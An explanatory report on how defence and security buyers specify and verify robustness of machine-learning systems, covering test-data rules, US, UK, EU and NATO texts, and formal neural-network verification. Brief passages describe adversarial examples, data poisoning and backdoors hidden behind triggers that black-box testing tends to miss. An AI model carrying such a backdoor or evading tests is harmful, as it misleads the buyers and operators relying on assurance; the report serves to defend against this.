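# Verifying that machine learning systems meet robustness requirements in defence and security procurement

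## What a robustness requirement says and when a buyer checks it

Defence ministries, police forces and border agencies buy systems that rely on machine learning, a way of making software by automatically adjusting a program to fit examples. Some detect vehicles in aerial images, and others match faces at passport gates. They have to work in fog, with dirty lenses, in places the developer never photographed, and sometimes against people trying to defeat them. Robustness is the ability of a system to keep behaving acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change, whether by accident or because of an opponent. A buyer who wants robustness has to write it down as a requirement and then gather evidence that the delivered system meets it, and both tasks are harder than they are for ordinary software.

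### Why good average accuracy is not robustness

In conventional software, a programmer writes out the steps the computer will follow, so an engineer can trace a requirement through the design to particular pieces of code and test each one. A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The developer runs the model on a large set of examples and adjusts the parameters to correct its wrong outputs until few remain. Computer-vision models can have up to hundreds of millions of parameters, according to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). These parameters generally have no plain meaning in terms of the task, so nobody can read them and see what the model will do with an image of a muddy lorry.

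The training examples are therefore part of the specification. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), makes this point and adds that, as a result, the developer may not know what to change when a trained model fails a test. If the examples include no snow-covered vehicles, the model has not been trained on them, even if the contract mentions them.

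Developers usually report accuracy, the share of outputs that are correct on examples kept out of training. This average can hide poor performance in particular conditions. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 vehicles, 900 in clear weather and 100 in fog. A detector that finds 855 of the clear-weather vehicles and 45 of those in fog has found 90% overall, but it has missed more than half of the vehicles in fog. The 90% is therefore a poor guide to how the detector would perform in a foggy valley. *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026) lists rain, fog and snow among the conditions that degrade vehicle detectors in drone imagery. Developers often leave such weather out of their tests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) reports that they build and evaluate most camera systems for spotting drones in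 clear air.

Splitting the average by weather only partly solves the problem. Testers of an aircraft know from physics that its behaviour changes sharply near the speed of sound and fairly smoothly elsewhere, so they can test a limited number of points and estimate the results in between. The US Department of Defense warns that, for most trained models, no theory predicts where the sharp changes occur, and failures can be scattered throughout the range of normal use. Standard experimental designs assume smooth behaviour between tested points, so they make such a system look more predictable than it is. The department's guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, with a planned spread of tests to estimate the average and a deliberate search for failures to find the worst case.

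### Accident, attack and the system around the model

Natural robustness concerns unintended changes, such as noise, blur, weather or a worn sensor. Many of these are cases of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Adversarial robustness concerns changes that an opponent makes on purpose. An input changed so that the model gives a wrong output is called an adversarial example. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) stress in *Lost in Vagueness* that attackers construct these changes to make an error as likely as possible, rather than making them at random. A weakness that turns up once in ten thousand ordinary images hardly matters if only the weather can trigger it, but it matters a lot if an opponent can find it and paint the triggering pattern on every lorry.

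Good performance in fog is no evidence that a model will withstand camouflage designed to fool it, and the reverse is also true. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that evidence from one type of change does not establish robustness to every other type. For attacks, the buyer also needs a threat model, which sets out the assumptions about what the attacker knows and can change.

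The model is also only one part of the system the buyer receives, which includes a camera, a data link, a computer, other software and an operator. Any of these can make the system more or less robust. For instance, engineers can pair a brittle model with a simpler, more dependable component and a monitor that switches to that component when the model looks unreliable. The US Department of Defense describes this arrangement, known as runtime assurance, and the extra testing it requires: testers must also show that the monitor detects trouble in time and that the switch works. The system can lose robustness if the small onboard computer stores numbers less precisely than the machine that trained the model, so a supplier's score from a workstation is only indirect evidence about the drone. For this reason, Dstl advises running most or all of the tests on the operational hardware.

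Verification means checking that a system meets the stated requirement, while validation means checking that the requirement was the right one. The US Department of Defense illustrates the difference with a hypothetical chemical weapons detector. If the contract rewards only a high chance of detecting an attack, the developer will put avoiding missed attacks above almost everything else when training the model. False alarms may then become so frequent that troops cannot use the detector, even though it passes verification.

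The word "validation" can mislead buyers. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) point out in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* that machine learning engineers use it for the repeated checks a developer makes during training to tune the model. A supplier's "validation accuracy" therefore does not show that anyone has asked what the mission needs.

### The five parts of a robustness claim

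The requirement "the system shall be robust" is too vague to test. Tamponi and colleagues show that requiring small changes in input to cause only small changes in output is still not specific enough, because somebody has to settle which changes, how small, and which output. They propose asking "robustness of what" and "robustness to what", and answering both questions for the particular use.

Specifying what must be robust often means choosing which errors to accept. Recall is the share of real targets that the system finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Raising one often lowers the other. A shop may accept false alerts to catch most thieves, while a filter that selects safe videos for children should reject some harmless ones rather than let a harmful one through.

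Official wording can be nearly as vague as the one-line version. *Measuring Robustness*, a discussion card for UK defence project teams, repeats the principle that a system should perform "as expected, within acceptable performance parameters". That is fine as a principle, but as a contract clause it would let buyer and supplier sign and later disagree about what it meant. Comparisons with people do not help much either. The US Department of Defense asks whether "detects targets as well as humans" refers to the best human or the average one, and to peak or general performance.

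A robustness claim is a checkable statement with five parts: the system, the behaviour, the conditions, the acceptance threshold and the confidence required. The acceptance threshold is the lowest measured value at which the buyer treats the requirement as met. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) argues that the conditions belong in the same sentence as the performance figure. It treats a robustness requirement as a performance requirement qualified by a stated range of conditions, including degraded sensors.

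Take an invented case. A defence ministry is buying a detector of military vehicles in drone imagery, and it requires the detector to:

- (a) find at least 90% of vehicles across the stated operating conditions, at 95% confidence;
- (b) find at least 80% in each named weather and sensor condition;
- (c) find at least 70% when an opponent without access to the model covers up to 5% of a vehicle's visible surface with printed patterns;
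- (d) undergo retesting after every change of model or sensor.

The three performance clauses break down as follows.

| Part of the claim | Clause (a) | Clause (b) | Clause (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Detector as delivered | Detector as delivered | Detector as delivered |
| Behaviour | Finds vehicles | Finds vehicles | Finds vehicles |
| Conditions | Whole stated range | Each named condition separately | Printed patterns on up to 5% of the visible surface; opponent has no access to the model |
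| Acceptance threshold | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Confidence | 95% | Not stated | Not stated |

The operating conditions are the stated range of places, weather, sensors, targets and uses in which the system must work. Engineers often call this range the operational design domain. Clause (b) addresses the averaging problem. The detector that found 45% of vehicles in fog could still reach 90% overall, but it would fail clause (b).

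The confidence level matters because a detector tested on a sample can score above its true detection rate by chance. A detector that really finds 85% of vehicles would still find 90 or more out of 100 about one time in ten. At 95% confidence, the lower end of the score's margin of error has to reach 90%. Clauses (b) and (c) name no confidence level, so a supplier could argue that finding eight out of ten vehicles in snow is enough to show compliance. The ministry should specify a confidence level for both clauses before it invites bids.

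Clause (c) contains a threat model and a perturbation set, which is the exact set of changed inputs over which the claim holds. The clause does not cover patterns on 6% of the surface or an opponent who captures a drone and copies the model from its memory, and the ministry has to decide whether it can accept that.

A bigger gap, and a matter of validation, is that the requirement doesn't limit false alarms. All three figures measure recall, so a detector that marked every patch of ground as a vehicle would pass (a), (b) and (c). A real contract would also need a ceiling on false alarms, measured under the same conditions. Setting any of these numbers is an operational judgement. *Measuring Reliability*, another of the UK discussion cards, describes it as balancing operational needs against the potential consequences of failure.

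### What the assessor can see

The evidence a buyer can gather depends on how much of the product its assessors can inspect. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes four kinds of access for large general-purpose models, and these carry over easily to a vehicle detector. With black-box access, assessors submit images and see the resulting detections. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as some of the internal signals behind a detection. White-box access opens up the whole model, including its parameters. Outside-the-box access is separate from these three and covers the material around the model: training data, source code, documentation and logs.

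Black-box testing is easy to arrange and can answer many questions, including whether the detector finds 90% of the vehicles in a given set of pictures. It is less useful for establishing whether any possible input could make the system behave badly. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that sampling cannot efficiently cover so large a space of inputs, and that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors. A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, so a tester who does not know the trigger will probably never set it off.

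The ministry's testers may want the model's parameters even though clause (c) assumes an attacker who cannot see or query the model. Testers can search for weaknesses faster with the parameters, and the threat model can turn out to be wrong.

### The points at which a buyer can check

Buyers start checking well before there is a product. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) describes the US route for buying software as a planning phase, in which officials write the strategies for acquisition, testing, security and support, followed by an execution phase of short cycles of building and testing. Other countries and agencies organise procurement differently, and official rules determine which checks are compulsory, but the opportunities to check come in much the same order.

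While officials are drafting the requirement, testers can check whether testing it would be practical. If clause (b) names fog, the test needs correctly labelled drone images of vehicles in fog. Some are available in HazyDet, a dataset described in the 2026 study of fog and drone detection. It contains 383,000 labelled objects seen from drones in haze, and is part real and part computer-generated. However, civilian vehicles in synthetic haze are a poor substitute for military vehicles under real cloud. If a ministry names six conditions but has images of only two, it should identify that gap while the requirement is still being drafted.

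At tender, the ministry can compare what bidders are willing to disclose. It can ask for a model card, which is a short document describing a model's purpose and known shortcomings, and a data card, which does the same for the training data. The US Department of Defense also suggests inviting bids at several levels of data sharing, so that the buyer can compare the price of more sharing with the testing it would save.

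The contract then sets what testers can access, and once it is signed, the supplier has little reason to hand over anything more. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems, tells test organisations to work with the programme manager on contract terms that give access to training data, trained parameters and training methods. The contract also needs terms for clause (d), including who pays for each retest.

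Supplier tests come next, and their value depends on the test data. Under the US Department of Defense manual, developers and testers share an ordinary test dataset, which may come from the same population of examples as the training data. A good score on it shows that the model has learned something, but is weak evidence that the model will work in new conditions, such as a different country in winter. The buyer therefore also needs an independent test dataset, which it withholds from the developer. The manual requires this dataset to share no examples with the others and to include cases unlike the training data.

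In developmental testing, testers look for faults and check specifications while engineers can still change the design. This is the natural stage to test clause (b) one condition at a time and to try out printed patterns for clause (c). In operational testing, typical users operate the whole system in realistic conditions, before or during fielding. This adds factors missing from the laboratory tests, such as vibration, a poor video link or an operator at the end of a long shift. Realistic tests are expensive, though, and the US Department of Defense accepts that operational tests cannot cover every condition of use, so a field trial alone is unlikely to establish whether a system meets clause (b).

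At acceptance the ministry sets the evidence against the four clauses and accepts the detector, restricts it (to clear weather, say) or rejects it.

The decision holds only until the data, the algorithm or the hardware changes, at which point Dstl calls for retesting. New training on snow scenes may improve detection in snow but worsen it in desert, and nobody will know until someone repeats the desert tests. Lugo and Davis traced a hypothetical AI programme through the planning documents for the US software pathway and found weak or missing guidance on what should trigger retraining and how to manage performance that drifts over time.

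The trigger in clause (d) is partial because it responds only to changes in the detector. If the opponent adopts new vehicles, or the ministry sends its drones to another region, the old test results no longer apply to the job, even though the model and sensor are the same. Owotogbe and colleagues list changes in data, deployment conditions and models among the reasons robustness evidence goes out of date. The ministry would do well to add a second trigger for any use outside the stated operating conditions, or a fall in the detection rate that its own analysts measure in service.

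## What defence rules and standards ask suppliers to show

The ministry in the invented example chose its own detection rates. American, British and European rules contain almost no such figures. They list the kinds of evidence a buyer should have, sometimes in detail, but let the people running each programme set the pass mark.

The rules also differ in whom they bind. A defence manual binds a ministry's own staff, and its requirements apply to a supplier only when those staff write them into a contract. The European Union's AI Act binds suppliers directly, but it does not cover purely military systems.

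### The US manual and its withheld data

DoD Manual 5000.101, in effect since 9 December 2024, contains the most detailed rules on test data. It covers operational testing and live fire testing, which examines whether a system can survive attack and whether a weapon has its intended effect. The US Department of Defense separates four datasets:

- Training data, which the developer uses to build the model. Testers may not use them to judge how it will perform in operations.
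- Validation data, which come from the same population of examples. The developer uses them to tune the settings that control learning.
- Test data, which developers and testers share to assess the finished model.
- Independent test data, which the testers keep to themselves.

The independent data set is the buyer's main protection against a model fitted too closely to the test. Testers must base it on existing scenarios, such as those used in defence planning, and allow for false or faulty inputs. It can contain real images, computer-generated images or both, and it should grow over time.

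The manual sets no minimum size for the withheld test set. Suppose the ministry withholds 40 images of vehicles in fog, one vehicle in each, and the detector finds 32. Its score of 80% matches clause (b), but with so few images the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 90%. Withholding the images kept the developer from training on them, but 40 images are too few to show that the detector meets the requirement. Test organisations have to define how much testing is enough. The manual suggests measuring how far the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the place where the system will work.

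The wording is also unclear about who may see the test data. One paragraph has developers and testers sharing the test dataset, but a later one requires test organisations to withhold "the test datasets" for independent testing. The later paragraph presumably means the independent set. A contract should specify which data will be withheld, or a supplier could claim a right to see them.

The manual gives little detail about the attack tests it requires. Live fire testing must include data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), evasion (deceiving a finished model), interrogation (querying it for information) and extraction. Security researchers often use "extraction" to mean copying a model by querying it repeatedly, but the manual's glossary defines it as retrieving information from data with AI techniques, which would cover much ordinary analysis. The printed patterns in clause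 (c) are a form of evasion. The manual doesn't specify how large such patterns may be, what the attacker knows or how far detection may fall. A programme could therefore report that it had tested evasion whether it tried a few stickers or spent a month on determined attacks.

How much of this testers can do depends on the contract terms. The manual calls for contracts to cover the training data, the model, and the developer's computing environment, software version records and safety documents, in enough detail for testers to check the supplier's own results.

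The manual excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which sequences of choices earn a reward. The department intends to add them when test procedures mature. The manual therefore covers the vehicle detector but not a chatbot that summarises its detections. This is a large gap, because in 2025 the department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies for products that include large language models (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

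The manual still appears to be in force. *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list of the Department of War, as the department now calls itself, includes the manual and records no changes to it. The list's newest entry is dated 10 July 2026. The director of operational testing must approve any exception for programmes under central oversight, but *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) describes cuts to that director's office.

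The US Department of Defense posted two guidebooks on developmental testing, one on software in January 2025 and one on AI that February, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. The AI guidebook, which is advice for government test teams, warns that rapid configuration changes make test results harder to generalise. It recommends supplementing physical tests with formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving properties of a system. The department left generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later editions, so the guidebook does little to fill the gap in the manual.

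### What Congress and the department have added

In December 2025 Congress passed the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which has three relevant sections on AI, two of them about security.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires a policy on the cybersecurity of AI across the Department of Defense, including standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The policy must address threats such as tampering with a model, copying it, attacking its supply chain and inserting hostile instructions into its input. The list does not include physical adversarial examples, such as a lorry painted to fool a camera, which need no access to any computer. The list is not exhaustive, so the department could add them, but it could also address every named threat without considering them.

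U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Department of Defense to draw up a security framework and then change its procurement regulations, or take similar action, so that contractors have to follow it. The framework must cover poisoned data, tampering and theft, with protection proportional to the risk. The strictest level, for the most capable systems, must resemble the protection given to national security systems. The department must also weigh the benefits of this security against slower development.

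A contractor could meet all of these security requirements and still deliver a detector that misses half the vehicles in fog. The requirements protect the model from being altered after testing, so that the test result still applies to the model in the field. They don't establish whether that result was good enough.

Section 1533 comes closer to a common measure of performance by calling for a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, due in June 2027. A contract signed before then could require the supplier to support a new assessment once the framework exists.

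The security deadlines have passed. The policy under section 1512 and a progress update under section 1513 were both due 180 days after enactment, in mid-June 2026, and a report to Congress on security practices was due on 31 August. Public records don't make clear whether the department delivered them. Its list of manuals includes one on cyber developmental testing, issued in February 2026, but none devoted to AI security. The department could have issued the policy as a directive or a memorandum, and it could have sent the reports to Congress without publishing them.

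Meanwhile, the department's leadership has pushed for faster adoption. Its January 2026 AI strategy created a board that can waive non-statutory requirements to remove barriers to adoption. The strategy lists testing and certification among the possible barriers. The board could in principle waive the rule on independent test data, which comes from a manual, but not the three sections of the act. A supplier should ask whether a programme has obtained a waiver, and a buyer who relies on another programme's test results should ask the same about that programme.

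A procurement memo of 20 October 2026 provides ready-made contract language, which robustness requirements mostly lack. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes the memo's templates for internal decisions, tenders and contracts. Officials can use them to require suppliers of large language models to provide documents showing that a model follows the administration's principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Compliance is mandatory. Harper mentions no robustness test, and the principles concern language models, so the memo would change little for the vehicle detector.

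On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence authorization act for the 2027 fiscal year. The contents list of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a section on standards for networked, autonomous weapons against small drones. The text was still a bill when the committee released it, so it placed no duty on suppliers.

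A separate Senate bill from October would require companies with AI contracts of $100 million or more to keep reporting after the sale. As Vincent describes it, they would have to report a security incident, such as a stolen model, within 72 hours, and a material weakness or worrying behaviour within seven days of finding it to be material. They would also have to certify every 90 days that their earlier information was still correct. These reports would help a buyer decide when to retest. Clause (d) currently ties retesting to changes of model or sensor. The maker of a modest vehicle detector would probably fall below the $100 million threshold.

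### The British directive

The main British text is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), published as Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936). It is broader than the US manual. It covers reinforcement learning in command systems and language models in personnel work as well as object detection, and leaves out only low-risk tools such as predictive text. It also distinguishes what staff "must" do from what they "should" do.

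JSP 936 defines robustness more narrowly than most engineers would, as responding appropriately to inputs outside a system's intended design. It uses "reliable" for correct operation within the design and "secure" for protection against an opponent. If the ministry's detector is designed for fog, its performance in fog is a matter of reliability, and its response to printed patterns is mainly a matter of security. A supplier who answers only the paragraph on robustness will therefore miss most of clauses (b) and (c).

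Under the three headings, project teams must define the operating conditions, set performance targets for them, and show that the system meets those targets, to a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. Testing must cover the whole range of operating conditions, including its edges and realistic rare cases, and must show that the system behaves safely outside that range. After an update, teams must check old behaviour as well as new. When they adapt a civilian robotic or autonomous product, they must identify how military conditions differ and test for any fall in performance.

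JSP 936's rule on test data is weaker than the American one. Teams must keep training, test and verification data separate, and a separate team uses the verification data to check the model. But that team does not have to work for the buyer, so a supplier could assign the task to another of its own departments. JSP 936 also only recommends collecting the verification data separately, where possible. If a team instead splits one collection of drone images in three, all three parts may show the same few valleys in the same weather, taken with the same camera.

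As in the United States, the requirements apply to suppliers through the contract. Teams must require suppliers to show that they are competent to deliver a product that can be trusted as much as its use requires. For a safety-related system, that means suitable people, processes and experience, plus evidence for the safety argument. A supplier who builds on third-party software, as nearly all do, must argue convincingly that the software has not undermined confidence in the result. The origin of all training and test data must also be documented. Contracts "should consider", but do not have to include, access to the data, algorithms and models over the system's life, which a buyer needs for retesting.

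The form of this evidence is becoming more standard. Whittaker's *AI and Defence* summarises a handbook from the UK's Defence AI Centre that offers templates for model cards and for system cards, which describe the whole system and its surroundings. Officials are likely to ask suppliers for evidence about the system as well as scores for the model.

Who approves a use of AI depends on its ethical risk rating, which combines the likelihood and severity of harm. Minor and moderate risks stay with the part of the ministry that holds the budget. Major and severe risks go to a central body such as the investment committee, and critical ones go to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants or, exceptionally, to ministers. Uses of AI in weapons get special attention. In parallel, teams add AI-specific risks to the safety case, the structured argument that the whole system is acceptably safe.

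The ethical rating can understate risk because officials base it on residual risk, meaning the risk that remains if every safeguard is in place and working as intended. For example, the detector might have a monitor to warn operators when fog makes the detector unreliable. If officials assume that the monitor works, the risk looks moderate and the project stays at a lower level of approval. But at the start of a project, nobody yet has the robustness evidence needed to show whether the monitor works in fog. JSP 936 requires a new assessment after material changes, and risk management throughout the system's life, so a failed test ought to raise the rating, but this depends on somebody reopening the question.

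The Ministry of Defence calls JSP 936 its principal framework for adopting AI responsibly, but the cover note describes many of the requirements as an "aiming point" because the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that cannot comply must understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. Only Part 1 is public. *Supporting Resources*, a page written for defence project teams, lists Part 2 as a toolkit for assessing ethical risk and notes that it is not available to the general public. A new supplier may therefore need an official's help to find out how the ministry will judge its response to the requirements.

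### European law, and the systems it leaves out

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and resist attempts to manipulate them. Where appropriate, suppliers must address threats such as poisoned data and adversarial examples. Suppliers must also declare their systems' accuracy figures in the instructions for use, but the Act sets no minimum accuracy.

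The act does not apply to systems that suppliers sell, or that authorities use, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the system's purpose. Suppose a company makes software that spots people in drone images. If it sells the software only to an army, Article 15 does not apply. If it also sells the software to a border agency to detect people crossing at night, the border version is a high-risk system and the company must comply with the article. If the army's copy later goes to the police for a use that the act lists as high-risk, the police must make sure it complies.

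Not all police and border systems are high-risk under the act. Its list of high-risk uses includes searching for a face in a crowd and detecting people at a border, but leaves out systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity. Article 15 therefore generally does not apply to passport gates that compare a traveller with their passport photograph, although these are one of the most common uses of face recognition at borders. It would usually not apply to software that finds only vehicles either. A buyer of either product who wants robustness evidence has to ask for it in the contract, much as an army does.

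Even where Article 15 applies, outside checks are limited. For most high-risk uses, the supplier assesses its own compliance. Remote biometric identification can require an independent assessment, which a public regulator carries out when the customer is a police or immigration authority. The act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay that could last until December 2027, so a tender should state which date it assumes.

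Tamponi and colleagues proposed asking "robustness of what" and "robustness to what" with this law in mind, because "appropriate" alone gives a supplier nothing to measure against. European standards bodies are supposed to supply some of that detail. The international ISO/IEC 24029 series already describes methods for assessing neural networks, including statistical sampling and mathematical proof, but does not specify what result an assessor should accept.

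Europe has advice rather than law for military AI systems. In 2025 the European Defence Agency, through which EU governments cooperate on defence, published the white paper *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*. It is a starting point for common practice, and national ministries can still set their own purchasing terms.

NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, similarly commit allies to define each AI application's intended uses and to test its safety, security and robustness within them throughout its life. The principles refer to national or NATO certification procedures but set no numerical requirements. The UK Ministry of Defence reported in 2024 that a NATO review board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI. If allies adopted a standard with common test methods, suppliers could reuse more of their evidence across countries.

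### Who sets the pass mark

The table compares the main texts.

| Text | Who must show it | What they must show | To whom | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoD Manual 5000.101 | Programme and test officials; suppliers through contracts | Results on withheld data and under several kinds of attack | Programme decision-makers; the director of operational testing for programmes under oversight | Each programme sets its own |
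| Sections 1512 and 1513 | The department; contractors once procurement rules change | Protection against tampering, theft and poisoned data | Congress; the department | Security in proportion to risk; no performance figure |
| JSP 936 | Project teams; suppliers through contracts | Performance across the operating conditions, and safe behaviour outside them | Risk owners, and approvers who depend on the risk rating | Each project sets its own, sometimes by matching existing performance |
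| AI Act, Article 15 | Suppliers of high-risk systems | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Mostly the supplier itself; an outside assessor for some biometric systems | "Appropriate"; the supplier declares its accuracy |
| NATO principles | Allied governments | Testing within defined uses | National or NATO certification bodies | None |

JSP 936 comes nearest to setting a threshold. Where AI replaces an existing method whose performance targets are still acceptable, a team may argue that the new system is at least equivalent overall. If trained analysts find 85% of the vehicles in the drone footage used to test the system, 85% becomes a defensible minimum. But this works only if somebody has measured the analysts' performance, in fog as well as in sunshine. The word "overall" could also allow a good average to hide poor performance in some conditions.

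There are good reasons for leaving the numbers open. A detector that finds 80% of vehicles may be useful for directing an analyst's attention but unacceptable for aiming a weapon. JSP 936 adds that some systems can tolerate individual errors if the overall outcome is acceptable, and that assurance which ignores this would lose much of the benefit of AI. The science is also unsettled. A page from the Department of Defense's developmental testing office, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, describes the methods and tools for assessing AI as still emerging. A figure fixed in a manual today might refer to a test that nobody trusts in three years, and suppliers would by then have tuned their products to it.

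This freedom means that the outcome depends heavily on the programme office. The US manual leaves the required performance figures to the process for setting requirements, and the department replaced its main requirements process in January 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University's log. Lugo and Davis found that US guidance on AI-specific controls is spread over supplementary documents, so offices rely on their own inconsistent interpretations. They list 20 main documents that a software programme may have to consult, but Manual 5000.101 is not among them, so a hurried office could easily miss the rule on independent test data. The office also cannot count on much central help. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the office overseeing responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

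The criticism of vagueness is therefore fair, but that does not mean rules should impose a universal 90% threshold. They could instead require every programme to set its own figure for each named condition, with a confidence level and a minimum amount of withheld data, and to explain its choice to somebody outside the programme. JSP 936 already does part of this by tying confidence to risk. Under its rules, the ministry would have to add the missing confidence levels to clauses (b) and (c), whereas under the US manual officials could test the detector against both clauses as they stand.

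## Mathematical proof that a network's output holds

Most image detectors are neural networks, models that pass numbers through layers of simple arithmetic units. The formal methods that the US guidebook recommends can sometimes prove that no change to the input within a stated limit will alter such a network's output. Testing cannot establish this because there are too many possible changes to try. A grey image 100 pixels square has 3^10,000 versions if each pixel may stay the same or move one brightness step up or down.

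A proof can show that a network's output holds for every change to an image in a stated set. But it doesn't cover changes outside that set, usually applies to one starting image at a time, and often applies to an idealised network that calculates without rounding.

### What a verifier tries to prove

An image classifier gives each label a score and outputs the label with the highest one. The margin is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the wrong labels. A verifier is a program that takes a starting image x and a perturbation set P(x) and tries to prove that:

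margin(x′) > 0 for every x′ in P(x)

Researchers usually define the set by letting each pixel change by up to a fixed amount. For example, a limit of 2/255 allows a change of up to two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, which a person would barely notice. For a vehicle detector, the property is instead that at least one box around the vehicle must keep a confidence score above the alarm threshold.

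A very small network is enough to show the main methods. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, both 0.5 at the start, and each may move by up to 0.1. It has two hidden units that use ReLU, an operation that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- margin = h1 − 2 × h2 − 0.5

At the starting point the margin is 1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the output is correct.

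**Interval bounds** track the lowest and highest value each unit can take. Both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so h1 lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and h2 between 0 and 0.2. The worst combination gives 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1. This is negative, so it doesn't prove that the network is robust. It doesn't show that the network is fragile either, because no input can produce this combination. The lowest h1 requires x1 to be 0.4, while the highest h2 requires x1 to be 0.6.

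**Linear bounds** avoid much of this error by tracking how each unit depends on the inputs. When x1 − x2 is between −0.2 and 0.2, h2 is at most 0.5 × (x1 − x2) + 0.1. Substituting this bound into the formula for the margin cancels x1 and gives a lower bound of 2 × x2 − 0.7. Since x2 is at least 0.4, the margin is at least 0.1, which proves robustness.

**Branch and bound** splits the problem into cases and bounds the margin in each. If x1 is no greater than x2, then h2 is zero and the margin is x1 + x2 − 0.5, which is at least 0.3. If x1 is greater, the margin is 3 × x2 − x1 − 0.5, which is at least 0.1. Both lower bounds are positive, so the network is robust over the whole set.

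The better methods also give a larger certified radius, the size of input change within which the output is guaranteed not to change. In this example, interval bounds can certify changes of up to about 0.083, while linear bounds and splitting can certify any change below 0.125, the point at which the true margin reaches zero.

Linear bounds were enough here, but in a deep network the gap between each line and the true curve builds up from layer to layer, and the verifier has to treat the two possible signs of an undecided unit as separate cases. Thirty undecided units could require more than a billion cases. Good verifiers discard a case as soon as its lower bound is positive, which often keeps the number manageable, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

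A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample, meaning an input in the set that breaks the property. Interval bounds on their own are sound but incomplete. In practice every verifier has a time limit, so even a complete one sometimes returns "unknown". A buyer should count those answers separately from passes and failures.

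### What verifiers could solve in 2025 and 2026

The main evidence on how well verifiers work comes from an annual competition, where the organisers run every tool on cloud computers of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered and one withdrew during the evaluation. There were 16 regular benchmarks, or sets of related questions, and nine extended ones that fewer teams had voted for. The benchmarks included image classifiers, aircraft controllers, malware detectors and power-grid models.

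The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. It solved 2,575 of about 2,700 regular questions (95%), with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. However, 1,080 of the questions concerned text classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters each, and it solved all of them, so the results for individual benchmarks are more useful to a buyer than the overall rate.

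The 2026 Verification of Neural Networks Competition had 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and six extended ones (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of 3,373 regular questions. The table gives its results on six benchmarks. Some questions change from year to year, so small differences between years mean little.

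| Benchmark | Size | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 parameters | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 parameters | 125 of 200 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million parameters | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million parameters | 175 of 200 | 177 of 200 |
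| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Simplified YOLO object detector | Images 52 pixels square | 61 of 72 | 66 of 72 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Every question about VGG-16, the largest network in the table, was solved, while the best general tool failed on more than a third of the questions about transformers, which were about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers use operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines. The questions also differed. Some of those for VGG-16 changed only one pixel, and each had about 20 minutes of computing time on average. The transformer questions had a limit of 100 seconds, and the people who designed them had already removed the easy ones. A supplier who reports having "verified a network with 138 million parameters" should therefore also state the perturbation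 set and the time limit.

A verifier can run out of time even on networks trained to be easy to verify. Konstantin Kaulen ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions about six such image classifiers, allowing 1,000 seconds per question. It ran out of time on 2,994 questions, or 5%, and on 14% of those about the worst network.

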